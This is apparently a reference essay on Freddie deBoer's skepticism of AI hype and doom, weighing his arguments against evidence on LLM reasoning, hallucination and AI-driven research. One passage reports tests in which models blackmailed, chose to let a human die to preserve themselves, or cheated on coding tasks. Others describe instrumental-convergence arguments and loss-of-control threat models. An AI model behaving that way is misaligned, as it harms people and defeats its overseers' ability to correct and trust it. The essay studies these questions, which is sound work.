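# Freddie deBoer's Newsletter and Its Skepticism of AI Hype and AI Doom

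## The newsletter and its argument against runaway AI

Freddie deBoer is an American essayist who has argued since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 that journalists, investors and technologists greatly overrate artificial intelligence. He makes most of this case in his Substack newsletter. His main subject is the large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. An LLM learns from vast amounts of text to produce text piece by piece. DeBoer makes claims about what AI systems can do, what they will do to the economy and daily life, and whether they could destroy humanity, and each kind of claim needs different evidence.

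In *Where am I?*, the newsletter's "about" page, deBoer lists a master's degree in writing and rhetoric and a PhD in English from Purdue University, where he studied writing assessment and standardized tests. He calls himself a Marxist but sees little sense in applying Marxism to present-day politics. He has blogged since 2008, and subscriptions are his main income. On his website, *My Next Book, All In Your Head, Available for Preorder Now* lists *The Cult of Smart* (2020), *How Elites Ate the Social Justice Movement* (2023), the novel *The Mind Reels* (2025) and a book on mental health culture scheduled for October 2026. *Freddie deBoer*, a profile in the libertarian magazine Reason, ranked the newsletter among Substack's "liveliest, most provocative, and most controversial" publications. The newsletter directory Reletter, in its entry *Freddie deBoer*, counts 1,146 issues and puts it 18th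 on Substack's chart of paid culture newsletters.

His main writings on AI are these:

- "Does AI Just Suck?", on the quality of what the systems produce, which RealClearBooks (2023) excerpted on August 18, 2023.
- An overview of his case in the Boston Globe, summer 2023.
- *Where Are the AI Skepticism Stories?*, November 2023, in which deBoer asks what AI can do now.
- "The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event", probably late 2023, in which deBoer argues that nobody has good grounds to expect runaway AI.
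- "Our Dystopian AI Future Isn't Skynet", May 10, 2024.
- "Some Say AI is the Greatest Invention in the World. I Don't Get It", which Woodbury (2025), in *AI is a Gimmick*, quoted in January 2025.
- *The Rage of the AI Guy*, 2025, in which deBoer argues, among other things, that LLMs do not reason.
- *So is Everybody Giving Up On, Like... Doing Things?*, June 25, 2025.
- A February 2026 offer to bet that the economy will stay "normal" for three years, which the economist Arnold Kling discusses in *AI and the Economy*.

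DeBoer argues most often with rationalists and effective altruists. The rationalists are the community around the forum LessWrong and Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, and they have discussed AI risk for many years. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to do the most good per dollar or hour, and many of them give AI risk high priority. Alexander is deBoer's most frequent opponent. They also disagree about deBoer's Temporal Copernican Principle, which says we should presume we do not live in an especially important period. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed forecast in story form. Its introduction notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within five years. AGI means AI that matches people at most intellectual work, and there is no agreed test for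 it. DeBoer calls anyone who expects AI to transform human life soon, for good or ill, an AI maximalist.

### Four conditions for doom

AI doom is the prediction that advanced AI will kill or permanently subjugate humanity. DeBoer's fullest answer to it is "The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event". He opens by saying that he is still looking for skepticism in mainstream coverage, so the essay is a sequel to "Where Are the AI Skepticism Stories?". He wrote that piece a year after ChatGPT's release, just before the news in November 2023 that OpenAI had ousted its chief executive, Sam Altman. The sequel most likely followed within weeks.

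The key event of the title is runaway AI, or the singularity, in which an AI rapidly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. DeBoer writes that almost no one thinks existing LLMs improve themselves in the way this requires, could acquire agency, or could plan to break out of the computers they run on. Doom therefore requires a "huge, sudden development" that makes self-improvement possible, leads to superintelligence, gives the systems intentions, and makes the superintelligence want to destroy humanity. He finds it "truly wild" that people accept all four as inevitable in public discussion. No one has produced equations showing that the event must happen, and in his view people who write about it keep moving between science and science fiction.

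Doom requires all four conditions to hold, so its probability is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. If each of these chances is 50%, the product is about 6%. At 90% each it is about 66%, and at 10% each it is one in ten thousand. DeBoer gives no numbers, so he has a good answer to anyone who calls doom certain, but he has not shown that it is improbable. Even a 6% chance of everyone dying would justify a great deal of worry.

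Some people who worry about an AI catastrophe reason much as deBoer does. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the case for catastrophe into six premises, gave them conditional probabilities of between 40% and 95%, and multiplied them to get a risk of roughly 5% by 2070. This reasoning led him to take the danger seriously, and he later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

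Chains of this kind also tend to produce probabilities that are too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, in which people estimate the later steps as if they had learned nothing from the success of the earlier ones. In deBoer's chain, superintelligence would be more likely once AI had begun to improve itself than it looks today. The chain also leaves out other routes, such as human engineers building a superintelligence without any self-improving machine, and each extra route adds to the total probability.

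### Whether an AI has to want destruction

DeBoer's fourth condition is stronger than most of his opponents think doom requires. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave their usual argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and *Superintelligence* (2014). They argue that a system planning toward almost any goal is less likely to succeed if someone switches it off or rewrites the goal, so preventing both is useful to it. Money, computing power and raw materials are useful for nearly every goal too. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because systems with very different final goals would find the same means useful. Omohundro's example is a robot whose designers want it only to play chess well. Without special precautions, he argues, it would resist being turned off, try to copy itself onto other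 machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. On this account, such a system would harm people because they were in the way of its goal.

The reply replaces deBoer's fourth condition with a weaker and more probable one: a powerful system has goals that leave out human interests. It leaves his third condition unchanged. Omohundro's robot plans far ahead to achieve one fixed aim, and we can learn only from experience whether training produces systems like that. It also matters how useful the extra power would be, since a system whose task takes an afternoon, or which can get what it needs by asking, gains little from seizing anything.

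Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), cite some evidence from tests in their online appendix. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical essay on the EA Forum, collects several of these cases. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, several companies' models chose to kill a human to preserve themselves in a hypothetical scenario Anthropic constructed, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet regularly cheated on coding tasks. These results count against the idea that intentions would have to come from nowhere, since the models already act against their makers' wishes in pursuit of something. They are weaker evidence of a lasting plan against humanity, because the self-preservation scenario was built to force the choice and cheating on a coding task can be just a shortcut.

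### Vague predictions and a shared premise

The first reason deBoer lists for doubting the singularity is that nobody has defined it. He sees no clear criteria for when runaway AI has begun and no test to detect it, so no prediction about it can be proved wrong. "That which is not definable cannot be falsifiable," he writes. He adds that the vagueness is convenient for journalists who want readers, researchers who want grants and companies that want a higher share price.

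This was a fair description of much that people wrote in 2023, but it fits less well now. Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to be as concrete as they could in *AI 2027*, and in February 2026 two of them graded their early forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on the quantities they had forecast was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary update that July put it nearer 75%. These forecasts were falsifiable, since they could be checked and found too fast. But the grades cover only the early part of the story, before any takeover, and deBoer's objection still has force against the later part. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, on a forum run by and for effective altruists, makes the same objection against Yudkowsky and Soares.

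He also holds that doom and utopia are essentially one prediction, and that readers hear less about utopia because it gets fewer clicks. He is right about the first two conditions. A machine would have to become superintelligent either to end disease or to end humanity, so anyone who doubts that step can dismiss both predictions. But people who agree that superintelligence is coming can still disagree about whether anyone will survive it, because that depends on what the machine does with its abilities, which AI safety researchers try to influence.

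### What AI research by AI shows

The evidence has changed most on the first condition. In 2023 self-improving AI was, as deBoer put it, an unproven leap. By 2026 AI systems were doing a substantial share of the work of building their successors.

On September 17, 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, released figures on Claude's share of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company's post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposes that the public track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and where the computing power goes. The Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026) described the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and documents of July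 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy.

By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI, but none of it was fully autonomous. An obvious weakness is that Anthropic used its own models to do the grading, and it sells those models.

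Other measurements support the same conclusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult moments in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff had unusual access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, and they reported that much of it allowed more than one interpretation.

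METR's estimate nevertheless substantially changed some forecasters' views. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise them. They attribute perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, which they calculate as a 1.7-fold speed-up, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of reaching that point before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) collected other reactions in *Quickly, There's No Time*. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano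 thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months, while many others remained skeptical.

So deBoer's first condition no longer depends on a leap that nobody has seen. AI speeds up AI research, and the share of work it leads rose steeply within half a year, with no single sudden event. It is still unclear whether each gain leads to enough further gains for the process to run away. Suppose that one doubling of AI's research ability leads to a further 0.7 of a doubling, that gain to 0.49 of a doubling, and so on. The gains level off at a little over three doublings in total, roughly a tenfold improvement. If each doubling instead leads to 1.2 more, every round of gains is bigger than the last. A 1.7-fold speed-up at one company in one autumn is consistent with either case.

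The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), gives reasons to doubt that runaway AI will happen. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. By one well-known estimate, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. A shortage of computing power could also hold back a laboratory, however many AI systems it had doing research. This is a better argument than deBoer's appeal to the absence of proof, because it identifies what would have to be true for runaway AI to fail.

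Faster research also doesn't settle his last two conditions. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company on a future in which AI fully develops its own successors and only computing power limits the pace. Anthropic says that whether people could then solve alignment, the problem of making AI pursue what its makers intend, is "something we are least certain about". It worries that rare faults could multiply from one generation of models to the next until people lose control. The first condition could therefore make the fourth more likely, though this mechanism is still a hypothesis.

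### The danger he accepts

DeBoer does expect a slower kind of harm from AI. In *Our Dystopian AI Future Isn't Skynet* (2024) he predicts that people will gradually let algorithms choose for them. He argues that they already do this with the next show on Netflix and the accounts they follow on Twitter. Next, he predicts, algorithms will decide what people buy, "with our apathetic consent". Government, bureaucracy and education may follow, and perhaps even political or military power. He blames the companies that own the technology and the investment behind them. He finds this future scarier than killer robots because he thinks it is more plausible. In June 2025 he returned to the theme in "So is Everybody Giving Up On, Like... Doing Things?", explaining that he would never have an LLM write for him, partly because he likes writing.

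The Conversation's *AI is an existential threat just not the way you think* makes a similar argument and adds that the process might be hard to reverse, because people are likely to become worse at making judgments as they make fewer of them for themselves.

The prediction starts from habits anyone can observe, as deBoer asks of other people's predictions. But he gives no date or measure for the later step from shopping to military power, and by the standard of his own doomer essay that step is speculation too. His prediction is also close to the views of some of the people he criticizes. In *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), Christiano described a catastrophe in which people hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue whatever is easy to measure, such as profits or reported satisfaction, until people can no longer steer their own society. Christiano counts this as a way for humanity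 to lose control to AI, and it requires no sudden leap in intelligence.

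## Whether language models reason and whether they have changed daily life

DeBoer fears that people will slowly surrender decisions to machines, which could happen even if the machines aren't capable, because people only have to defer to them. He doubts that they are capable, though he came to this subject fairly late. In the opening of "Does AI Just Suck?", which RealClearBooks excerpted in August 2023, he says he had mostly written about philosophical questions and humanity's terrible record at prediction, and not about what existing systems could produce. Now he wondered whether people were so desperate for the next era of history that they had mistaken "not-very-impressive predictive text and image compilers" for the future. By 2025 he was firmly claiming that LLMs cannot reason because they predict text.

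### The argument from mechanism

An LLM repeatedly computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, picks one and adds it to the text. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues called such systems "stochastic parrots" because they recombine text statistically without understanding it. DeBoer defends the name as accurate in his February 2026 essay *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?* He was writing about Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post to one another, which the columnist Ross Douthat had presented as a sign of great things to come. DeBoer saw programs feeding each other prompts, which he called a "parlor trick" older than ChatGPT.

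He gives the argument most fully in "The Rage of the AI Guy", from the summer of 2025, where he answers the political scientist Yascha Mounk, who had pointed out that models can translate, diagnose and write code. "It doesn't matter what LLMs can do," deBoer replies, because the parrot critique describes how they work, and he sees "no mental space in which reasoning could occur". He pairs this critique with the Chinese room, a thought experiment the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. In it, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching symbols to symbols, and his answers look perfect to Chinese speakers outside the room. Searle concluded that following the rules is not understanding.

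Someone who accepts Searle's argument can deny that a program understands anything no matter how well it performs, so he cannot use the argument to predict what the program will fail at. DeBoer nevertheless uses it to explain why ChatGPT had just lost badly at chess to a video game console from 1978, writing that this happened "because it literally cannot reason".

If losing at chess is evidence that LLMs cannot reason, winning must be evidence that they can. Suppose someone starts at even odds and thinks a machine that cannot reason would lose the game 90% of the time, while one that can reason would lose half the time. A loss should make him about 64% sure that the machine cannot reason, and a win should lower that to about 17%. If a win would not change his estimate, a loss should not change it either. A commenter in The Motte's *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 4, 2025*, a thread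 on a debating forum, asked whether a chess-focused LLM with a high rating would change deBoer's mind.

The chess game was an informal test in June 2025, when an engineer, Robert Caruso, set ChatGPT against an old Atari chess program on its beginner level. ChatGPT lost track of its own pieces and was defeated. Other language models have done better, so the defeat shows only how well that one model plays chess. In 2024 the researcher Adam Karvonen described a small model that he had trained only on written records of games. It played like an ordinary amateur, and he could work out the position of the pieces from its internal activity, although it had never received a picture of a board.

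A skeptic can avoid this difficulty by naming specific tasks. *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023) came out in the same month as "Does AI Just Suck?" and reached a conclusion close to deBoer's, but based it on 21 problems that anyone could later give to a newer model.

### Learning to predict

The journalist Kelsey Piper objects that the parrot label describes an early stage of training. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a reply to a different skeptic, she installs GPT-2, a model that has learned only to continue text, and types "who was the president in 1880". The model continues with an invented story about a president resigning under fire. Chatbots go through further training that rewards them for following instructions and for accuracy, so they answer the question. GPT-2 is also very weak, as Piper admits, which exaggerates the contrast. One of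 her readers replied that the later training only shifts the probabilities, and that a finished chatbot still predicts tokens. This reply correctly describes how a chatbot produces text, but it leaves open what the model computes before each token.

Alexander takes up that gap in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, which came out the same month as deBoer's Moltbook essay but does not mention deBoer. Evolution shaped the human brain for reproduction, and according to the theory of predictive coding, the brain learns largely by predicting what the senses will deliver next. Yet a person doing algebra is not thinking about reproduction or sensory prediction. Similarly, a model that has learned to predict tokens may have acquired quite different procedures because they helped it predict. Alexander's example is how Claude decides where to break a line of text. Anthropic's researchers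 found that it represents the relevant quantities as positions along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves.

This shows that a model trained to predict doesn't necessarily only match patterns. Researchers still have to examine the procedures inside an LLM to determine whether they deserve to be called reasoning.

### What researchers found inside

DeBoer made one claim about the inner workings of LLMs that researchers could check directly. In the February essay, he contrasts human thought with a process that produces one token at a time, with no information about a sentence's last word while producing the first.

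Anthropic had tested this eleven months earlier. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how its researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and studied how it produced a rhyming second line. They found the concept "rabbit" active before the second line began, though they had expected Claude to improvise until the last word and only then look for a rhyme. When they suppressed that concept, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed. Changing the internal state changed the last word, so that state helped determine the ending. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* noted that the finding contradicted the common picture of LLMs as sophisticated autocomplete, which is also deBoer's picture.

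A few examples from one company's closed model would be thin evidence. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, therefore ran a simpler test on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. They collected 105 opening lines for each of ten rhymes. For any two rhymes, such as "-ing" and "-ight", they averaged a model's internal activity near the end of the opening lines and took the difference:

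change = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

They then added this change at a single token of a new poem. Most of the models now ended the second line on the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Earlier words in the line changed too. One of Google's Gemma models had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and after the intervention it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues also removed the first line and the final word and had each model complete what was left. Every model produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so the words in the middle of the line were already leading to that rhyme.

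DeBoer's claim about the last word is therefore false, even for models far smaller than the ones he was writing about. But rhyming requires planning only a few words ahead, and Maar and colleagues cite several studies that found LLMs weak at laying out longer plans. They also quote a sharper version of deBoer's objection, that a system that spends a constant time on each token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. Newer models partly get around this limit by writing out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The model reads its earlier steps as it writes the next one, so it can build on previous results and use more computation on hard problems.

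Language models carry out some intermediate steps before they write anything. When Anthropic asked Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it found that Claude first represented that Dallas is in Texas, then that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer became Sacramento. Claude represented an intermediate conclusion and used it to reach the next one, which is the purpose that the "mental space" deBoer says models lack would serve.

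The same research also supports some skepticism. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts. When researchers asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes described doing a calculation that they found no trace of inside the model. When it added 36 and 59, one internal path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, but its explanation described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. These inaccurate explanations undercut another of deBoer's arguments. He observes that LLMs usually deny that they can reason when asked, and wonders why they would lie, but a model's account of its own workings is poor evidence either way.

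### Invented facts

Researchers call it a hallucination when an LLM presents a false statement as fact. DeBoer produced one in ten minutes. He misremembered the contestants on an old television show, and ChatGPT confirmed his mistake, though a list he found through Google contradicted it. Teachers told him about student essays with invented citations. He thinks the main problem is that hallucinations happen at all, and unpredictably, rather than how often they happen. A user who must check everything saves little work, and in some jobs even one sudden error is unacceptable.

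He adds that hallucinations are "getting worse as these models get more powerful", and some evidence from the spring of 2025 supported that. On OpenAI's own test of questions about people, its new o3 model hallucinated 33% of the time and o4-mini 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. But when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model's reasoning version was about 80% less likely than o3 to make a factual error.

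A month later, OpenAI researchers offered an explanation in "Why Language Models Hallucinate". Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns a tenth of a point on average, so developers who chase high scores end up with models that guess. On one set of obscure questions, o4-mini answered almost everything, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right, got 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The newer model gave nearly as many right answers and about a third as many wrong ones, so deBoer's claim that stronger models hallucinate more does not hold as a general rule.

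Anthropic's research suggests how the remaining errors arise. The company found that Claude says by default that it lacks the information, but that recognizing a familiar name switches this default off. If Claude recognizes a name but knows nothing else about the person, the default can still switch off, and Claude then makes up something plausible. When the researchers switched the default off artificially, Claude repeatedly stated that an unknown "Michael Batkin" plays chess.

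His practical warning has held up better than the trend he described. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted an editors' note from the New York Times, which had attributed to the Canadian Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre a remark he never made. An AI tool had summarized his views and presented the summary as a quotation, and the reporter had not checked it. The case shows that newspapers still need to check what AI tools produce, though one case cannot establish how often 2026 models err.

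### Problems nobody had solved

A system that only recombines its training text should do badly on problems with no published answers, which are common in mathematics. Commenters on The Motte were already citing a language model's gold-medal result at that summer's International Mathematical Olympiad as evidence against the view that these models are just parrots, and harder tests followed.

FrontierMath is a set of unpublished math problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, shortly before "The Rage of the AI Guy", the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

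Unlike a benchmark question, the Jacobian conjecture had no known answer. It concerns rules that turn, say, three numbers into three new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a rule measures how much it stretches or squeezes space around each point. The conjecture, from 1939, was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, so that the rule never flattens anything, then another rule of the same kind can undo it. By July 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. The counterexample is an explicit rule that meets the condition but sends different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in "A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample" that it is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would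 be highly unlikely to find it.

The model recombined symbols it had seen before only in the loose sense that every mathematician does. "LLMs don't reason" was wrong as a claim about what they can accomplish. Neither the counterexample nor the game against the Atari is evidence about whether they understand anything.

Some of his narrower doubts hold up. He wrote in 2025 that nobody had properly tested at scale whether AI teaches well. In November 2026, Education Week reported on a Stanford review that found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect, and that AI had no consistent benefit. The Argument's Piper partly shares his doubts about AI's prose. She never wants to hear the words "stochastic parrot" again, but she grants that AI does not write as well as some journalists.

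### Technology that needs no advocates

DeBoer's second argument doesn't depend on any theory of how LLMs work. If indoor plumbing disappeared, he writes, nobody would have to publish wounded essays about how important it had been, and the same goes for cars, fire and electricity. In his words, "transformative technology insists upon itself." Douthat's column was headlined "Pay More Attention to AI", and deBoer takes the need for such appeals as evidence against AI's importance. He had already used the plumbing comparison in the essay that Woodbury discussed in January 2025.

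"The Rage of the AI Guy" tests the comparison by looking for visible change. Within 25 years of the car becoming a mass consumer product, anyone in the United States could see its effects by walking outside. Anyone on a hill above a town could see electrification at night. News of Queen Victoria's death in 1901 spread around the world much faster than news of King William IV's had in 1837. By contrast, deBoer says, a film from 2025 looks much like one from 2015. In February 2026 he announced that for the rest of the year he wanted to hear only about what AI was "actually, genuinely doing, now, today", not what it would do.

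This is a reasonable rule for debate. DeBoer complains that enthusiasts compare AI to fire and then ask for realism when someone points out its limits, and a demand for present evidence stops them from doing both. But it is a poor test of importance, because it measures whether people still disagree. Several of his examples once needed advocates. Edwin Chadwick campaigned for years in the 1840s to get drains and clean water into English towns. About nine in ten American farms still had no electricity in the mid-1930s, half a century after Edison opened his first power station in New York, and it took a federal program to connect them. DeBoer also cites the fall in maternal deaths. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic disinfect their hands, and the death rate dropped from about 18% in April to about 2% in June, but many of his colleagues remained unconvinced.

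A reader objected in the comments under the February essay that the car's importance was not obvious in 1880. Karl Benz only patented his car in 1886, but the objection still holds. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908. Four years later, the United States had fewer than a million motor vehicles, about one for every hundred people. After twenty-five years, it had about 24 million, or one for every five. ChatGPT had been available for four years in November 2026. If it gets the twenty-five years that deBoer allows the car, the comparison is not due until 2047. This longer timescale does not support anyone who promised a transformation within a few years, and deBoer is arguing mostly with those people.

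### What AI was doing by late 2026

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, roughly one person in seven worldwide. No car spread that fast, though trying a free website costs far less than buying a car. The number is also weak evidence of how much people's lives have changed, because it doesn't measure what they use ChatGPT for. DeBoer suggested in 2025 that many use it just as they used to use Google.

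Programming is a clearer case. In the same month as deBoer's demand for proof, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote, in a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". According to an October securities filing reported by Infobae, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But Lifland and his co-forecasters estimate that Anthropic's overall research pace is only about twice its historical rate. The engineer Charity Majors, whom Willison (2026) quoted in June, saw real leaps in what some software teams could do, but also saw teams shipping code faster than their engineers could read it. Still, these programmers would notice if LLMs vanished tomorrow, so in their work AI passes deBoer's plumbing test.

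Prescribing medicine has changed much less, and AI's lack of ability does not seem to be the main reason. In a Microsoft study published in October 2026, an AI system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. That same month Utah began letting an AI issue new prescriptions without a doctor's visit, which the company behind it calls a first in the United States. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the pilot covers acne, that the AI chooses from a short list of creams and similar treatments, and that a physician approves each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew common medications. Nearly everywhere else a human clinician still decides what to prescribe, so deBoer's observer on the hill would see no change since 2022.

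His other known statement on AI from February 2026 is the wager that Kling discusses, which restates the test of visible change in terms of unemployment, GDP and wages. He wrote both the wager and the Moltbook essay before the FrontierMath score, the Jacobian counterexample and the September figures on Anthropic's code came out, so he was not responding to them in either.

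## The disputes over our place in history and over effective altruism

DeBoer wants proof of what AI is doing now partly because he thinks any prediction of a revolution starts out very improbable. He explained why in 2024, and Alexander replied that September. In 2023 they had argued about whether effective altruism, which gives AI risk high priority, stands for anything distinctive and worthwhile.

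### One lifetime in 300,000 years

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has predicted that AI will soon bring about the most consequential revolution in history. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle*, deBoer asked how likely it was that the most important period in human history would overlap with Harari's own life. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years. DeBoer adds 50,000 years of future, which he considers conservative, and assumes Harari will live for 100 years. The chance is then 100 in 300,000, which is about 0.033%, or one in 3,000. DeBoer printed ".33%", which is ten times too high, but the correct figure strengthens his argument.

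He takes the name from cosmology, where the Copernican principle is that humans do not observe the universe from a privileged position. He wants commentators, especially those who discuss AI, to presume the same about their position in history. He allows that people could be living in a special time, but says that is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence. He also answers two reasons for thinking the present is obviously unusual. Only about 7% of all humans who have ever lived are alive today, fewer than many people suppose. He also thinks progress has slowed sharply since about 1970, arguing that electricity, sanitation and flight changed life far more than the iPhone did.

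One in 3,000 is the right number only if the most important century is equally likely to fall anywhere in those 300,000 years. Alexander, in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, attacks that assumption, starting with two checks. Humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The biggest climate shock, he says, is happening now. Both fall within deBoer's lifetime, although by deBoer's count each had about one chance in 3,000 of doing so. (Alexander has just corrected the decimal point, but he calls them "three-in-a-thousand coincidences" anyway.)

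The climate check is weaker than the nuclear check. Alexander concedes in a footnote that a warming 130,000 years ago was larger, though it took several thousand years. By contrast, nobody had nuclear weapons before 1945, so no earlier century could have had a Petrov incident.

### What to count

Alexander's main argument, which he adapts from the philosopher Toby Ord, is that the probability depends on the reference class, the set of cases over which one spreads it. Asteroids strike regardless of what people are doing, so he accepts deBoer's count of years for them. The greatest playwright in history is more likely to appear when many people are alive, so he counts people for that case. Inventions and new weapons come from technical and economic progress, so he estimates when the biggest will arrive by asking how much of all progress has happened during deBoer's life.

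World GDP has risen from about $40 trillion to about $120 trillion a year in that time, so two-thirds of all growth in absolute terms happened in that period. But on this measure a slightly better tractor can count for more than the invention of farming, so Alexander prefers logarithms, which give every doubling the same weight, and gets 20%. Because deBoer stresses the slowdown, Alexander repeats the exercise with total factor productivity, the part of economic output that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Using productivity figures he says he got by "eyeballing" a paper, he gets 35% in absolute terms and 15% in logarithms, and settles on 15%.

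These shares depend heavily on where the count begins. GDP has tripled once in deBoer's lifetime, which is 20% of the total only if the count starts at about half a trillion dollars a year, from which GDP has tripled five times. If the count starts with five million hunter-gatherers, each living on the equivalent of $500 a year, GDP has tripled nearly ten times, and deBoer's lifetime accounts for only about 10%.

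The choice of reference class determines how much evidence a believer needs. The last column below gives how many times more likely the evidence must be if the claim is true than if it is false, for the claim to reach even odds.

| What one counts | Example | Share in one lifetime | Evidence needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | Largest asteroid strike | 0.033% | About 3,000 times likelier |
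| People | Greatest playwright | 7% | About 13 times likelier |
| Technical and economic progress | Greatest invention | 15% | About 6 times likelier |

Alexander then moves from inventions to the singularity, which he defines, following the economist Robin Hanson, as an economic change as large as the Agricultural or the Industrial Revolution. If each of those two revolutions had a 15% chance of falling within a period that contains 15% of all progress, the expected number in that period is 2 × 0.15 = 0.3. The chance of at least one is slightly lower, 1 − 0.85² or about 28%, which Alexander rounds to 30%. As a check, he notes that the Industrial Revolution was only three or four lifetimes ago.

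Two events are a very small sample for estimating a rate. The 15% also describes past progress, which didn't include a third revolution, so it applies to the future only if the coming decades bring a similar amount of progress. Alexander grants that such details could change his results by a factor of two or three. Even 10% would be far too high to dismiss as absurd. He suggests perhaps 7% for an apocalypse, but admits that he doesn't know how to calculate it.

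He also thinks people should abandon such starting probabilities quickly. Only 0.05% of people are born in Los Angeles, he says, but someone who sees the Hollywood sign from the maternity ward should disregard that number. A reader commenting on deBoer's essay made the same point, saying that the rarity of plane crashes is no comfort once a wing has come off. DeBoer concedes the principle when he makes an exception for extraordinary evidence. So the two writers disagree about how strong the evidence must be and whether AI supplies it, and answering the second question requires looking at AI itself.

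### DeBoer's rejoinder

DeBoer replied in *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*. He insists that ordinary times are by definition more common than extraordinary ones, and that by Alexander's reasoning people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had just as much cause to think their times extraordinary. He accepts the 15% for the sake of argument, but says growth has slowed so much that nobody should count on an exponential climb.

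His evidence is the economist Robert Gordon's history of American growth, which he illustrates with two time travelers. An American who jumps from 1910 to 1960 finds plumbing, electric light and refrigerators in most homes, and infant mortality down from about 15% to 2.6%. One who jumps from 1960 to 2010 finds mostly better versions of the same things. Infant mortality has fallen again, to 0.6%, but this drop saves far fewer children than the earlier one did.

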